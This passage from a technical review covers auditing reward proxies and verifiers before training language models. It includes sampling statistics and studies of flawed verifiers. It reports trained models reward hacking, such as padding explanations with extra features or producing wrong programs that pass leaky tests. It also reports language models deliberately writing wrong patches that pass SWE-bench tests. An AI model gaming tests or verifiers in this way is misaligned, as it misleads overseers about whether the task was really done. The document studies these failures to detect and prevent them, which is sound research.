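The 95% interval is this estimate plus or minus 1.96√(s²/n + t²/N), where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the reference and proxy scores, t is the standard deviation of the proxy scores, n is the number of audited programs and N is the size of the pool. If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and their correlation is 0.9, the margin is ±0.045, compared with ±0.098 from the 25 reference scores alone. If the correlation is 0.3, the margin widens to ±0.116.

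The estimator is much older than its current name. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces it to survey sampling in the 1970s and missing-data research in the 1990s. Later versions let the coefficient vary. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed coefficient, and that with a suitable one its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from the references alone.

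In a small audit, that coefficient is hard to estimate because the developer has only the same few references to work from, and chance makes proxies look better than they are. With 20 references and a proxy unrelated to them, the squared sample correlation still averages about 0.05, so a useless proxy appears, on average, to save about 5% of the reference evaluations. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that its formulas for planning sample sizes depart noticeably from simulated results below 20 labelled samples. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. At 0.4, Arawjo finds that using the judge is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels, somewhat less than the 1.67 times that the simple formula gives.

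An audit still needs reference evaluations when the correlation is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating-scale data, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures. This is probably because a judge's slight bias looks like a real effect when its scores are precise.

The correction also requires that the audited candidates be a random sample and that the proxy not have been trained or tuned on their reference scores. Both requirements are easy to break. A developer who has tuned a judge's prompt on 25 human labels needs different labels to measure the gap between the judge's scores and human labels.

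### Choosing what to audit

Random sampling finds errors at the rate they occur in the pool, so the agreement figure needs no adjustment. But random sampling is bad at finding rare faults, which training could later make common. If a fault affects 1% of candidates, a random sample of 50 will miss it completely about 61% of the time.

Auditing the candidates with the highest proxy scores is a better way to find outputs that the proxy overrates, such as programs that pass the tests without doing the task. These errors matter because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. But this approach misses good candidates with low proxy scores, such as correct answers in a format the checker can't read. It also makes the proxy look worse overall. The signed gap is too high because of the optimizer's curse, and the correlation is usually too low because the top scores are close together.

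When the audit has to settle a particular choice, such as which of three policies to keep, the most useful pairs to compare are those among the leading candidates. Comparing them finds the ranking reversals that would change the decision, but it does not reveal an error that all the leading candidates share or a fault in candidates already ruled out. Leading candidates also tend to be close in quality, which makes them hard to rank, so selection error is usually higher among them than in the whole pool.

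Cases where several proxies disagree are also worth checking, because at least one proxy must be wrong. Checking them reveals each proxy's individual faults but misses the faults they share, which is a serious weakness if the proxies are similar models or copies of the same test suite. A proxy's agreement with the reference on these cases understates its overall agreement, because they exclude the easy cases that every proxy got right.

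A related method, which labels only the cases where the candidates' answers differ, can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to choose between them. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four combinations of model and prompt at sorting 385 banking queries by intent. All four gave the same answer to 338 queries, so they were all right or all wrong on each of these, and labelling them could not affect which combination was best. To find a combination within one percentage point of the best, random sampling needed 222 labels on average, sampling only from the 47 disputed queries needed 28, and a more elaborate adaptive method needed 24. Labelling only the disputed queries cannot establish whether any of the four is good enough, because that also depends on the other 338.

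Developers can also use probes, which are candidates built to contain a suspected fault, like the padded explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues used. Probes don't depend on what the starting policy produces, but they only find faults that someone has thought of. An agreement rate measured on probes mostly reflects how many of each kind the developer chose to write. Developers can't reweight it to get the agreement rate on the policy's outputs unless they know how often the policy produces each kind, so it is best to report probe results separately for each fault.

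For samples from an existing pool, reweighting can remove the bias. Suppose a pool has 1,000 candidates, and a developer audits 20 of the 100 with the highest proxy scores and 20 of the other 900. The proxy is wrong about six of the audited top candidates and one of the audited others. The raw error rate is 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. But each audited top candidate represents five in the pool, and each of the others represents 45. The weighted count is 6 × 5 + 1 × 45 = 75 errors in 1,000, or 7.5%. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, since one more error among the audited lower scorers would raise it to 12%.

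Ao and colleagues prove that if the proxy score influences which cases a developer audits, the plain average of the differences between proxy and reference can stay wrong however many cases are audited. Their correction weights each audited difference by one over the probability of auditing that case. It works only if the developer records these probabilities and gives every case at least some minimum chance of being audited. If the developer never audits low-scoring candidates, no weighting can recover the proxy's errors on them.

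A sensible plan for a small audit is to use some of the reference evaluations on a random sample and the rest on top scorers, disputed cases and probes. The random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the proxy's error rate, while the other cases are more likely to reveal a damaging fault.

### Stopping when the best candidate is clear

A developer who only needs to choose the best policy can stop evaluating the clearly bad ones early. Statisticians study this as best-arm identification, which means finding the best of several options, or arms, with as few noisy trials as possible. The number of trials an arm needs grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between its average and the best arm's, so if the difference is half as large, the arm needs about four times as many trials.

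A proxy can reduce the number of reference evaluations needed, but it cannot replace them entirely. Ao and colleagues show that two situations can produce the same proxy scores but have different best arms. Any method that uses only those scores will choose the wrong arm at least half the time in at least one of the two situations.

*Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the control variate to this problem. Its algorithm, PROBE, first runs a batch of real trials on every arm to estimate how much variance remains after the proxy correction. It uses a cautious upper bound on that variance, because a chance overestimate of the correlation would make it stop too soon. It then works in rounds, halving the permitted error each time and dropping any arm that falls too far behind the leader. If the correlation ρ were known in advance, the proxy would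 reduce the number of trials to 1 − ρ² times the number needed without it. PROBE comes close to this reduction, but the initial batch adds some trials.

In a simulation with eight arms, Ma and colleagues gave the best arm the lowest average proxy score and the worst arm the highest. The proxy still saved trials once its correlation with the reward reached about 0.4, because the method uses how the two scores vary together within each arm and ignores the proxy's ranking of the arms. The method therefore needs a proxy score for each trial. For a robot, the world model would have to predict the outcome from the same starting position as the real attempt.

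They also tested PROBE on a choice between two pricing rules for car loans, using a model of customer behaviour fitted to real applications. Without a proxy, the method needed 105,200 simulated customer responses on average. Using two general-purpose language models as proxies reduced this number by 3.3% and 9.1%. A language model fine-tuned on past applications reduced it by 50.5%, and a model designed for tabular data reduced it by 61.4%. The tabular model's correlations were 0.82 and 0.76 on the two rules, while the weakest proxy's was only 0.01 on one of them.

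These methods give strong guarantees, but many audits can't run enough evaluations to use them. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, the initial batch in the car loan test needed 372 trials per pricing rule, far more than the 20 to 30 real trials typical in robotics. In one of Ao and colleagues' experiments, none of the 1,000 runs of a method that makes few assumptions about the data had reached a decision after 2,000 rounds. In another of their experiments, using proxy scores to decide which human judgements to buy cut the cost by only 3%. A developer with 30 robot trials can still drop clearly worse candidates early and use the remaining trials on the others, but should not expect a 95% guarantee when those are close.

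### Which rewards are worth labelling

In *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues studied which rewards a policy needs in order to learn, which is a different problem from identifying the best policy. They started with recorded moves without rewards. A selection strategy chose a limited number of states, and they revealed the true rewards there and set all others to zero. They then trained a policy on this data with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action, and measured the policy's true return.

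They compared several simple strategies on six small tasks, averaging over 100 random seeds, and on four simplified Atari games. *Visitation* favours the states that appear most often in the recorded data. *Uniform* gives every state an equal chance. *Guided* starts like visitation and gradually shifts towards states that lead to the most valuable state found so far. The table shows the average return on four of the small tasks and the return from the best possible selection of the same size.

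| Task | States labelled | Visitation | Guided | Uniform | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, with a reward for every move | 10% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Tree, where moves sometimes go astray | 10% | 6.1 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 17.1 |
| Grid beside a costly cliff | 30% | −463 | −370 | −1,275 | −84 |
| Two rooms joined by a single square | 50% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

No strategy was best on every task. Uniform sampling was the worst of the three on the first three tasks but easily the best in the two rooms, where the only reward is at a goal that the recorded data rarely reach. On the cliff task, the best simple strategy relabelled states during training, choosing those that the partly trained policy visited, and earned −93 with 30% of states labelled. This suggests that an audit should check the proxy again on outputs from early in training, as well as on those of the starting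 policy.

The large gap between the simple strategies and the best selection shows how much the choice of states to label can matter. The best selection is hard to find, however, because there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 of 50 states. Adding one state at a time, always the one that improves the trained policy most, matched the best selection on all four tasks in the table. But this requires training and evaluating a policy for every possible addition, which a developer with a small evaluation budget cannot do.

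The best selections shared some features that a developer could look for without such a search. They included states along the most rewarding routes, nearby states from which the policy could recover after a mistake, and, even when the budget was small, states with heavy penalties. The experiments had no proxy and set unlabelled rewards to zero, whereas in an audit those rewards would keep their proxy scores. A label would then be useful only where the proxy is wrong, so the goal would not need one if its proxy score were accurate. Still, an error on a rare but decisive state could do more harm than many errors on states that hardly affect what the policy learns, even though it would barely change an average agreement figure.

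## Auditing verifiers before training language models

Researchers need an exact reward to test whether an audit predicts the damage from a flawed verifier, and most tasks don't have one. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore chose a task in which a program can compute the exact reward. They audited seven kinds of deliberately flawed verifier and trained a language model against each. During training they also scored every output with the exact reward, but did not use that score to update the model.

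### A task with a computable true reward

The model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked an AI agent's request, such as a request to send an email. Engineers call these programs authorization policies, but Arunkumar and colleagues call them gates, which avoids confusion with the policy being trained. A gate checks a request's ten features, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and any earlier violations, against an ordered list of rules and applies the first rule that matches. The oracle tabulates the gate's decisions on all 124,416 possible requests.

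A set of features is sufficient for a decision if their values determine it regardless of the other features. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. For example, if a gate blocks interns from sending passwords and allows everything else, the user's role and the presence of a password together are a minimal sufficient reason for a block, though neither is sufficient alone.

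The exact reward compares the features an explanation cites with the minimal reasons for the decision. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall, R, is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason gives the highest share. The reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. One explanation from late in a training run cited eight features, only three of which belonged to any minimal reason. Its precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its reward was 0.75/1.375, or about 0.55.

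This reward is exact only if the list of cited features is right. A fixed program makes that list by matching phrases in the text. Arunkumar and colleagues checked the program with a language model but not with human readers.

### What the audit found

The audit used six kinds of explanation across 60 requests. Five kinds differed in what they cited: a whole minimal reason, half of one, all ten features, only irrelevant features, or no features. The sixth named the wrong decision. The table gives each verifier's selection error, the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order.

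| Verifier | How it differs from the exact reward | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Checks only whether the explanation names the right decision | 0.504 |
| Sufficiency | Scores only how far the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.132 |
| Noisy extraction | Misreads whether each feature is cited, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30% | 0.043, 0.143, 0.308 |
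| Coarse taxonomy | Treats related features as the same | 0.030 or 0.048, depending on the group |
| Stale gate | Works from a copy of the gate with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042, depending on the rule |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 |

(The judge's figure comes from a second audit, which used 60 requests from the kind of gates used in training.)

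The sufficiency verifier cannot detect padding, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. An explanation that cites all ten features therefore gets the highest possible score on every request. Suppose the only minimal reason has four features. Citing two of them gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for a true reward of 0.67. Citing all ten features gives a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, for a true reward of 0.57. The sufficiency verifier scores the second explanation higher, because all ten features determine the decision and the two alone do not. The recall-only verifier has the same weakness, since citing more features never lowers recall.

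The stale gate shows how much an audit depends on its reference. It is missing its most influential rule, so it makes the wrong decision on 10.1% of all possible requests. The audit could measure this only because it used the current gate as the reference. A developer who also used the stale gate as the reference would have found no error.

### Hacking, starvation, dilution and no harm

The trained model was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that had first learned to imitate example explanations. Each run lasted 150 steps, with eight explanations per step, and ended with a test on 96 requests to four gates that were not used in training. The starting policy had a true reward of 0.731 on this test. Two runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues define the damage from a flawed verifier as the shortfall from that average.

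Training against the sufficiency verifier led to reward hacking. The proxy reward ended at 0.940 on the test requests, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the true reward fell to 0.639. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations got slightly shorter, so monitoring only their length would have missed this increase. Training against the recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour, with the proxy reward ending at 0.974 and the true reward at 0.692.

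The outcome-only verifier produced what Arunkumar and colleagues call starvation. Nearly every explanation gave the right decision, so all eight explanations in a group usually received the same reward. Their advantages were zero, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The true reward ended at 0.714, slightly below its starting value.

Noisy extraction diluted the useful part of the reward. At a 5% misreading rate, the true reward still rose to 0.821. It ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs at 15%, and at 0.641 at 30%. With ten features, a 15% rate per feature means that about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading. The damage also depended on the training method. In an earlier version that did not limit the size of each update, the true reward fell to 0.083 in the run with 15% noise and to 0.401 in one of the runs with the exact reward.

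The other three verifiers did little or no harm. The runs with a stale gate ended at 0.875 and 0.840, even though the verifier's own scores averaged only 0.619 and 0.458 near the end of training. Those scores were far too low but mostly in the right order, and GRPO uses only differences within a group. The runs with the coarse taxonomy ended at 0.844 and 0.806. The second result fell short by 0.065, just over the 0.05 limit Arunkumar and colleagues had set for a harmless verifier.

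Training with the language-model judge ended at 0.865, about the same as training with the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected hacking because the judge was optimistic about the starting policy's explanations, giving them an average of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. On the audit's probes, however, the judge was pessimistic, with a signed gap of −0.067. This difference is a reason to include samples from the starting policy in an audit as well as constructed probes.

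### A formula for the damage, and its replication

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results in one relation:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the verifier's selection error in the second audit, and u is the share of training steps that produce an update, which happens when the eight rewards are not all equal. The slope β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

In the first sufficiency run, the selection error was 0.209. The eight rewards were equal in 68 of the 150 steps, leaving 82 useful steps, so u = 82/150 = 0.547. The verifier is optimistic, and the relation gives damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207. The measured damage was 0.871 − 0.667 = 0.204.

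Most cases fit less closely. For the outcome-only verifier, the relation gives a damage of 0.071, less than half the measured 0.158. For the judge, it gives 0.057, but the measured damage was 0.006. When Arunkumar and colleagues predicted each run from a fit to the other twelve, the average error was 0.042, about a third of the average damage.

Their explanation for the two slopes is that an optimistic verifier gives high rewards to some bad behaviour the policy can reach, so training moves the policy towards it. A pessimistic verifier mostly gives good behaviour too little reward, which wastes updates but does not push the policy in one bad direction.

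They wrote down in advance that training against the sufficiency verifier would increase the number of citations, but they have no timestamp to prove it. They fitted the slopes afterwards and ran the second audit after the first set of training runs, so the good fit to those runs describes results they already had. They also took the values of u from complete runs. A short pilot run could estimate u before training, but the estimate might be too high for a verifier whose rewards become equal only gradually.

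The main test was a second implementation in another software framework, with predictions recorded before the runs. It covered eight configurations of model, preliminary training and numerical precision, using Qwen3-4B and the similarly sized Phi-3.5-mini. The table compares the relation with the measured damage for four verifiers, first in the original runs and then in the first replication runs.

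| Verifier | Original runs, from the relation | Original runs, measured | Replication, predicted | Replication, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.207 | 0.204 | 0.311 | 0.084 |
| Outcome-only | 0.071 | 0.158 | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Stale gate | 0.045 | −0.003 | 0.051 | −0.004 |

(The replication predictions use the slopes as refitted on the full 96-request test. The slopes originally registered would have predicted almost twice as much damage.)

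The size of the damage did not replicate. Across ten comparisons in the new implementation, the sufficiency verifier caused losses of between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible reasons, including the number of trainable parameters, weight precision and training length, but none explained the difference. Starting from a stronger policy turned one null result into clear damage, but the damage did not grow steadily with further preliminary training.

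The direction of the effect held up better. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and always did more damage than the stale gate. The recall-only verifier again led to padding and cost 0.122. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same amount of selection error and useful updates, with refitted slopes of 0.565 and 0.175. The ratio between these slopes is 3.2, but its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. The order was not perfect either. The relation predicted the most damage from the outcome-only verifier, which did less than two others. (It cost 0.019 and 0.094 in two later runs, so its damage also varies a lot by chance.)

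These results support using an audit to decide which of several verifiers looks most dangerous, but not to forecast how many points a model will lose if trained with a flawed verifier. All the models had about four billion parameters, and an attempt to train one with eight billion ran out of memory. The evidence on damage comes from one family of tasks. In the original set, the outcome-only, recall-only, judge, 5% noise and 30% noise results each came from a single run.

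Arunkumar and colleagues tried to extend the training result to real access rules by converting 14 public authorization policies into gates with exact rewards. The audit gave similar results on these gates, with selection errors of 0.488 for the outcome-only verifier and 0.165 for the sufficiency verifier. But the training results were inconclusive. The minimal reasons contained only one or two features, the untrained model already scored 0.759, and even the run with the exact reward skipped 85 of its 150 updates. None of the differences in damage was distinguishable from zero.

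They also found that padding learned on the artificial gates carried over to the real ones, where the model trained against the sufficiency verifier cited nearly every feature. Its recall of 0.965 made up for its low precision and gave it the highest average score of the six models tested, at 0.779, so a developer who looked only at this combined score would have chosen it despite its reward hacking.

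### Leaky test suites

No exact reward is available for code, so Zhang used a larger test suite as the reference to study what happens when a model trains on a suite that accepts some wrong programs. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions, the number of runs and the criterion for a harmless result before collecting the data.

Zhang calculated each task's leakiness from 16 programs that the untrained model wrote for it. Leakiness is the share of programs that fail the larger suite among those that pass the original tests. If ten of the 16 programs pass the original tests and three of those ten fail the larger suite, leakiness is 0.3. Zhang then trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward for one set and the larger suite for the other. Each set had five 400-step runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

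Leakiness measured before training predicted where the original tests would reward programs that failed the larger suite. The rank correlation across tasks was 0.80, and adjusting for difficulty barely changed it. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. For two other models of similar size, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. However, 16 samples can be too few to estimate leakiness on a single task. On one task, only four samples passed the original tests. None of the four failed the larger suite, but the true leakiness could still have been as high as 0.60. Failures later appeared during training on 74 tasks that the audit had scored as clean.

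A program that fails the larger suite may still be correct, because some of the suite's tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or required an arbitrary convention. Zhang's first attempt to check the labels by hand failed because eight of 24 verdicts depended on faults in the tests. A second attempt also failed. Zhang then classified all 2,821 outputs labelled as wrongly rewarded under written rules and found that 47.6% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. An earlier version of the rules had put the share at 68.8%. The shares for the other two models were 45.4% and 62.8%, although Zhang checked the 62.8% figure least thoroughly.

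Despite these errors, the leaky suite did little measurable harm to performance on new tasks. Models trained on the larger suite solved 0.20 percentage points more of the 292 held-out tasks, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75 points on this advantage. Zhang had decided in advance to count anything below 1.5 points as harmless. That limit looks generous, because training improved the models by only about two to three points on one group of held-out tasks and by less than two on the other. Even a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of that gain. The leaky suite did make training progress look better than it was, because models trained on it received 8.4 points more reward.

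GRPO's advantage calculation helps explain the small effect. When a right and a wrong program for the same task both pass the tests, they get the same reward and the same advantage, so the update does not favour the wrong one. The update reinforces only wrong programs when every passing program in the group is wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed. The untrained models also already produced most of the recurring errors, and the rate of wrongly rewarded output did not rise during training.

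Zhang repeated the training for 800 steps with the two other models and again found no growth, although for one of them the test was too weak to rule out a moderate increase. The result therefore applies to small models, short programs and accidental gaps in the tests, and provides little evidence about a more capable model that can work out what the tests check.

The audit predicted well where rewards would be wrong, but there is no consistent evidence that it predicted where learning would suffer. On held-out tasks that the audit had flagged as leaky, the larger suite was ahead by 1.6 points with the first model, but the leaky suite was ahead by 1.4 points with the second.

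### Wrong patches in larger coding environments

In larger coding tasks, a model must change an existing code base to resolve a reported problem, and the verifier runs the project's tests on the change, or patch. Rajan audited 49 such tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by asking a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. A task counts as hackable if such a patch passes but behaves differently from the known correct fix.

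The result depended heavily on the model that wrote the patches. With Claude Sonnet 4, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable, compared with an average of 57.8% over three runs with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both models had seen part of the correct fix, labelled as the solution to avoid. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. Any report of a hackability rate should therefore name the attacking model, and a low rate from a weak attacker is weak evidence that the tasks are safe for training a stronger policy.

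Comparing each patch with the correct fix also changed the result. An earlier version of the study reported 28.6% for the weaker model, but on three of the tasks counted in that figure, the only patches that passed were the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the correct fix, 31% of its passing patches were that fix. An audit that counted every passing patch from an attacker as an exploit would have reported these correct fixes as faults in the tests.

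Patches can also differ harmlessly from the correct fix, for example in formatting or in the order of results. Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent, whose developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests. Of these patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the correct fix on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case described in the task. A language model reviewed the 19.4% and judged 6.9% of all the patches to be wrong. Counting every patch that either this model or a second reviewing model judged wrong raises the share to 10.5%. Similar reviews of two other sets of training data gave 5.4% and 2.3%, and no person checked any of the models' judgments.

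Attacking a verifier can reveal wrong answers it would accept, and checking ordinary attempts shows how often models already submit them. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, an attacking model found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 9 of 112 tasks (8%). Among 1,344 passing patches from leading models on the same benchmark, Rajan's checks confirmed only 12 as wrong (0.9%). Both figures are lower bounds, and they aren't directly comparable because the first counts tasks and the second counts patches. At the start of training, the patches a policy is rewarded for would be closer to the ordinary ones, but it might later find wrong patches like the attacker's.

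Rajan also tried to validate the audit against 134 public sets of benchmark results. Tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher than other tasks of the same rated difficulty, mostly because they were simply easier. When Rajan combined three attack runs and compared hackable tasks only with other tasks that the attacking model could pass, the hackable tasks still had a modestly higher pass rate.

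Repairing the tests was harder than finding the faults. A language model wrote new tests, and of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct fix, so adding them would have penalized correct answers. In one set of repairs, a language-model judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. All the tasks in this part of the study came from two of the benchmark's 12 code repositories, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. The gap between the judge's verdicts and the test results is still a strong reason to run every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong patch.

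Tests can also be too strict, which a search for exploits will not reveal. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 training tasks that covers both kinds of error. Language models first looked for test requirements that the task description did not mention. Before recording an error, they had to produce an alternative fix and run it to show that the tests rejected it. The language models still had to judge whether that fix was a reasonable solution. The usual repair added the missing requirement to the task description without giving away the solution, and 184 of 588 attempts passed all the checks.

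### Bugs in the checker itself

Sometimes the fault lies in how the verifier reads an answer. Ray adapted fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of unusual inputs, to search for such faults before training. The method generates altered answers to known tasks and looks for those that the verifier accepts but a stricter version of the verifier rejects.

Ray built verifiers with deliberate but realistic bugs for arithmetic, calls to outside software tools, and short programs. They accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers respectively, while the strict versions accepted none. These rates mean little because Ray chose both the bugs and the answers that would expose them. The effect of each correction is more informative. The first arithmetic verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more precisely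 reduced it to zero. For tool calls, checking the values as well as the format helped most, cutting the wrong calls accepted from 374 to 187 out of 500. Ray added the checks one after another, so the effect of each also depends on the order.

To see whether a learner would exploit the bugs, Ray ran two simple search procedures that choose among ready-made answers and favour those with high rewards. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, one of them ended with an average reward of 0.967, but only 15% of its answers were correct by the strict standard. With the strict verifier, the reward and the share of correct answers were both 0.762. Ray did not train a language model, and the ready-made answers already included ones that exploited the bugs. The experiment therefore shows that rewards can steer a search towards answers that exploit a bug when such answers are available, but not how soon a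 language model would produce one.

A stricter verifier is not always better, because it may reject correct answers in an unfamiliar format. A low rate of wrongly accepted answers can also be meaningless if the verifier can't parse the answers. In one of Ray's tests, an existing validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but it had failed to parse any of them. The set contained no correct calls, so the test couldn't show whether the validator would have rejected those too. An audit should therefore include correct answers in several formats and report how many the verifier could parse.

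Such differences are large among verifiers already used for mathematics. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that reliability varied by 41 percentage points between widely used implementations, mostly because of how they handled spaces and line breaks. At least one also accepted wrong answers predictably, depending on the size of the number. Two teams that train on the same problems with different verifiers may therefore be using noticeably different rewards.

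## Which disagreements harm training and which do not

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the proxy that agrees best with the reference trains the best policy, as developers who audit proxies usually assume. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics, using language models as verifiers. Three frontier models scored the results and also served as the reference for agreement. The researchers measured agreement on the verifier's "criterion met" verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as Arunkumar and colleagues' exact reward.

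Two verifiers with about the same agreement had opposite effects on training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. When Qwen3 8B was the policy, training it against Gemma 4 26B gave a score of 0.34, as good as with the larger Gemma 4 31B, whose F1 was 0.83. Using Qwen3 8B as its own verifier left it worse than before training. Agreement still helped identify the weakest verifier, LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54. Policies trained against it scored low, and the smallest ended well below its untrained level.

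Part of the reason is that an agreement figure counts every error, while a training update responds only to some of them.

### How an update uses the scores

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO change the policy to raise its expected reward. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so an error in the proxy reward matters only if it changes that comparison. Suppose a policy writes four answers, A to D, with reference scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows the advantages GRPO would calculate from different proxy scores.

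| Error | Proxy scores for A, B, C, D | Advantages for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Every score is 0.2 too low | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| A and D have each other's scores | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | −1.34, +0.45, −0.45, +1.34 |
| D's score is 0.6 too high | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | +0.90, −0.30, −1.51, +0.90 |
| All scores are equal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

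As in earlier examples, an error that is the same for every answer changes nothing, and equal scores produce no update. When the scores of A and D are swapped, training makes the worst answer more likely and the best one less likely. In the fourth row, the proxy is wrong only about D, but that error raises the average enough to give B a negative advantage, so training discourages B even though its score is correct.

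An error can also differ between prompts and still cancel if it is the same for all answers to one prompt. Such errors lower a correlation across prompts but do not affect GRPO. Plesner and colleagues point to a similar mismatch in their own measure, F1. It weights all rubric criteria equally, but the reward weights them differently, and GRPO then compares total rewards within each group.

### Harmful, harmless and beneficial errors

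*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies reward errors by comparing training on the proxy with training on the true reward. An error is harmful if it leads to reward hacking or slows the rise in true reward, benign if it makes almost no difference, and beneficial if it makes the true reward rise faster.

The theory considers a single prompt and a policy that holds a number, called a logit, for each possible output. A higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, where the outputs have no features in common, the logit of output y changes at the rate

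π(y) × [r(y) − V]

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its proxy reward, and V is the policy's average proxy reward. An output therefore becomes more likely only if its reward is above average, and a rare output changes slowly whatever its reward. The paper's categories follow from this formula.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| An output has the wrong score, but the score is below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless the output is the best one |
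| The output is one that the starting policy hardly ever produces | Harmless |
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad but common output scores above average, though below the best one | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
| A mediocre but common output gets a low score | Can be beneficial, because it prevents a stall |

The argument for beneficial errors is based on the last two rows. In one of the paper's simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the starting policy produces the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. Training on the true reward then raises the best output's logit at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre output's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The policy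 soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, and the average reward approaches 0.8. The mediocre output then has almost no advantage, and the best one is too rare to have much effect, so training stalls.

If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the average reward is −0.98. The best output is then the only one above average, so only its logit rises. The paper proves that the training time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The saving also depends on how similar the outputs are. If the mediocre and best outputs share features, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and training need not stall. If their features are opposed, the policy may never reach the best output.

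These proofs assume a single prompt, a very simple policy and exact gradients. The result for rare outputs also gives little assurance that a rare exploit will stay harmless throughout a long run, because the starting probability that counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially with training time.

An experiment with the language model Qwen3-1.7B tested the stalling argument. Each prompt contained two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, and a response counted as correct only if it followed both. One proxy gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other rewarded only fully correct responses. When the model initially found one instruction much easier than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both proxies tended to work well. In some cases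 with a large initial difference, however, the model learned both instructions from partial credit but failed with the stricter reward.

The category of an error thus depends on both the policy and the proxy. To judge which errors matter, an auditor needs to know the starting policy's average proxy score on each prompt and roughly how often that policy produces each kind of output.

### Correct rankings that teach slowly

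A proxy can rank every output correctly and still work poorly as a training reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this through reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy's scores over the outputs the current policy produces for a prompt. Policy-gradient updates depend on how far apart these scores are, which ranking accuracy does not measure.

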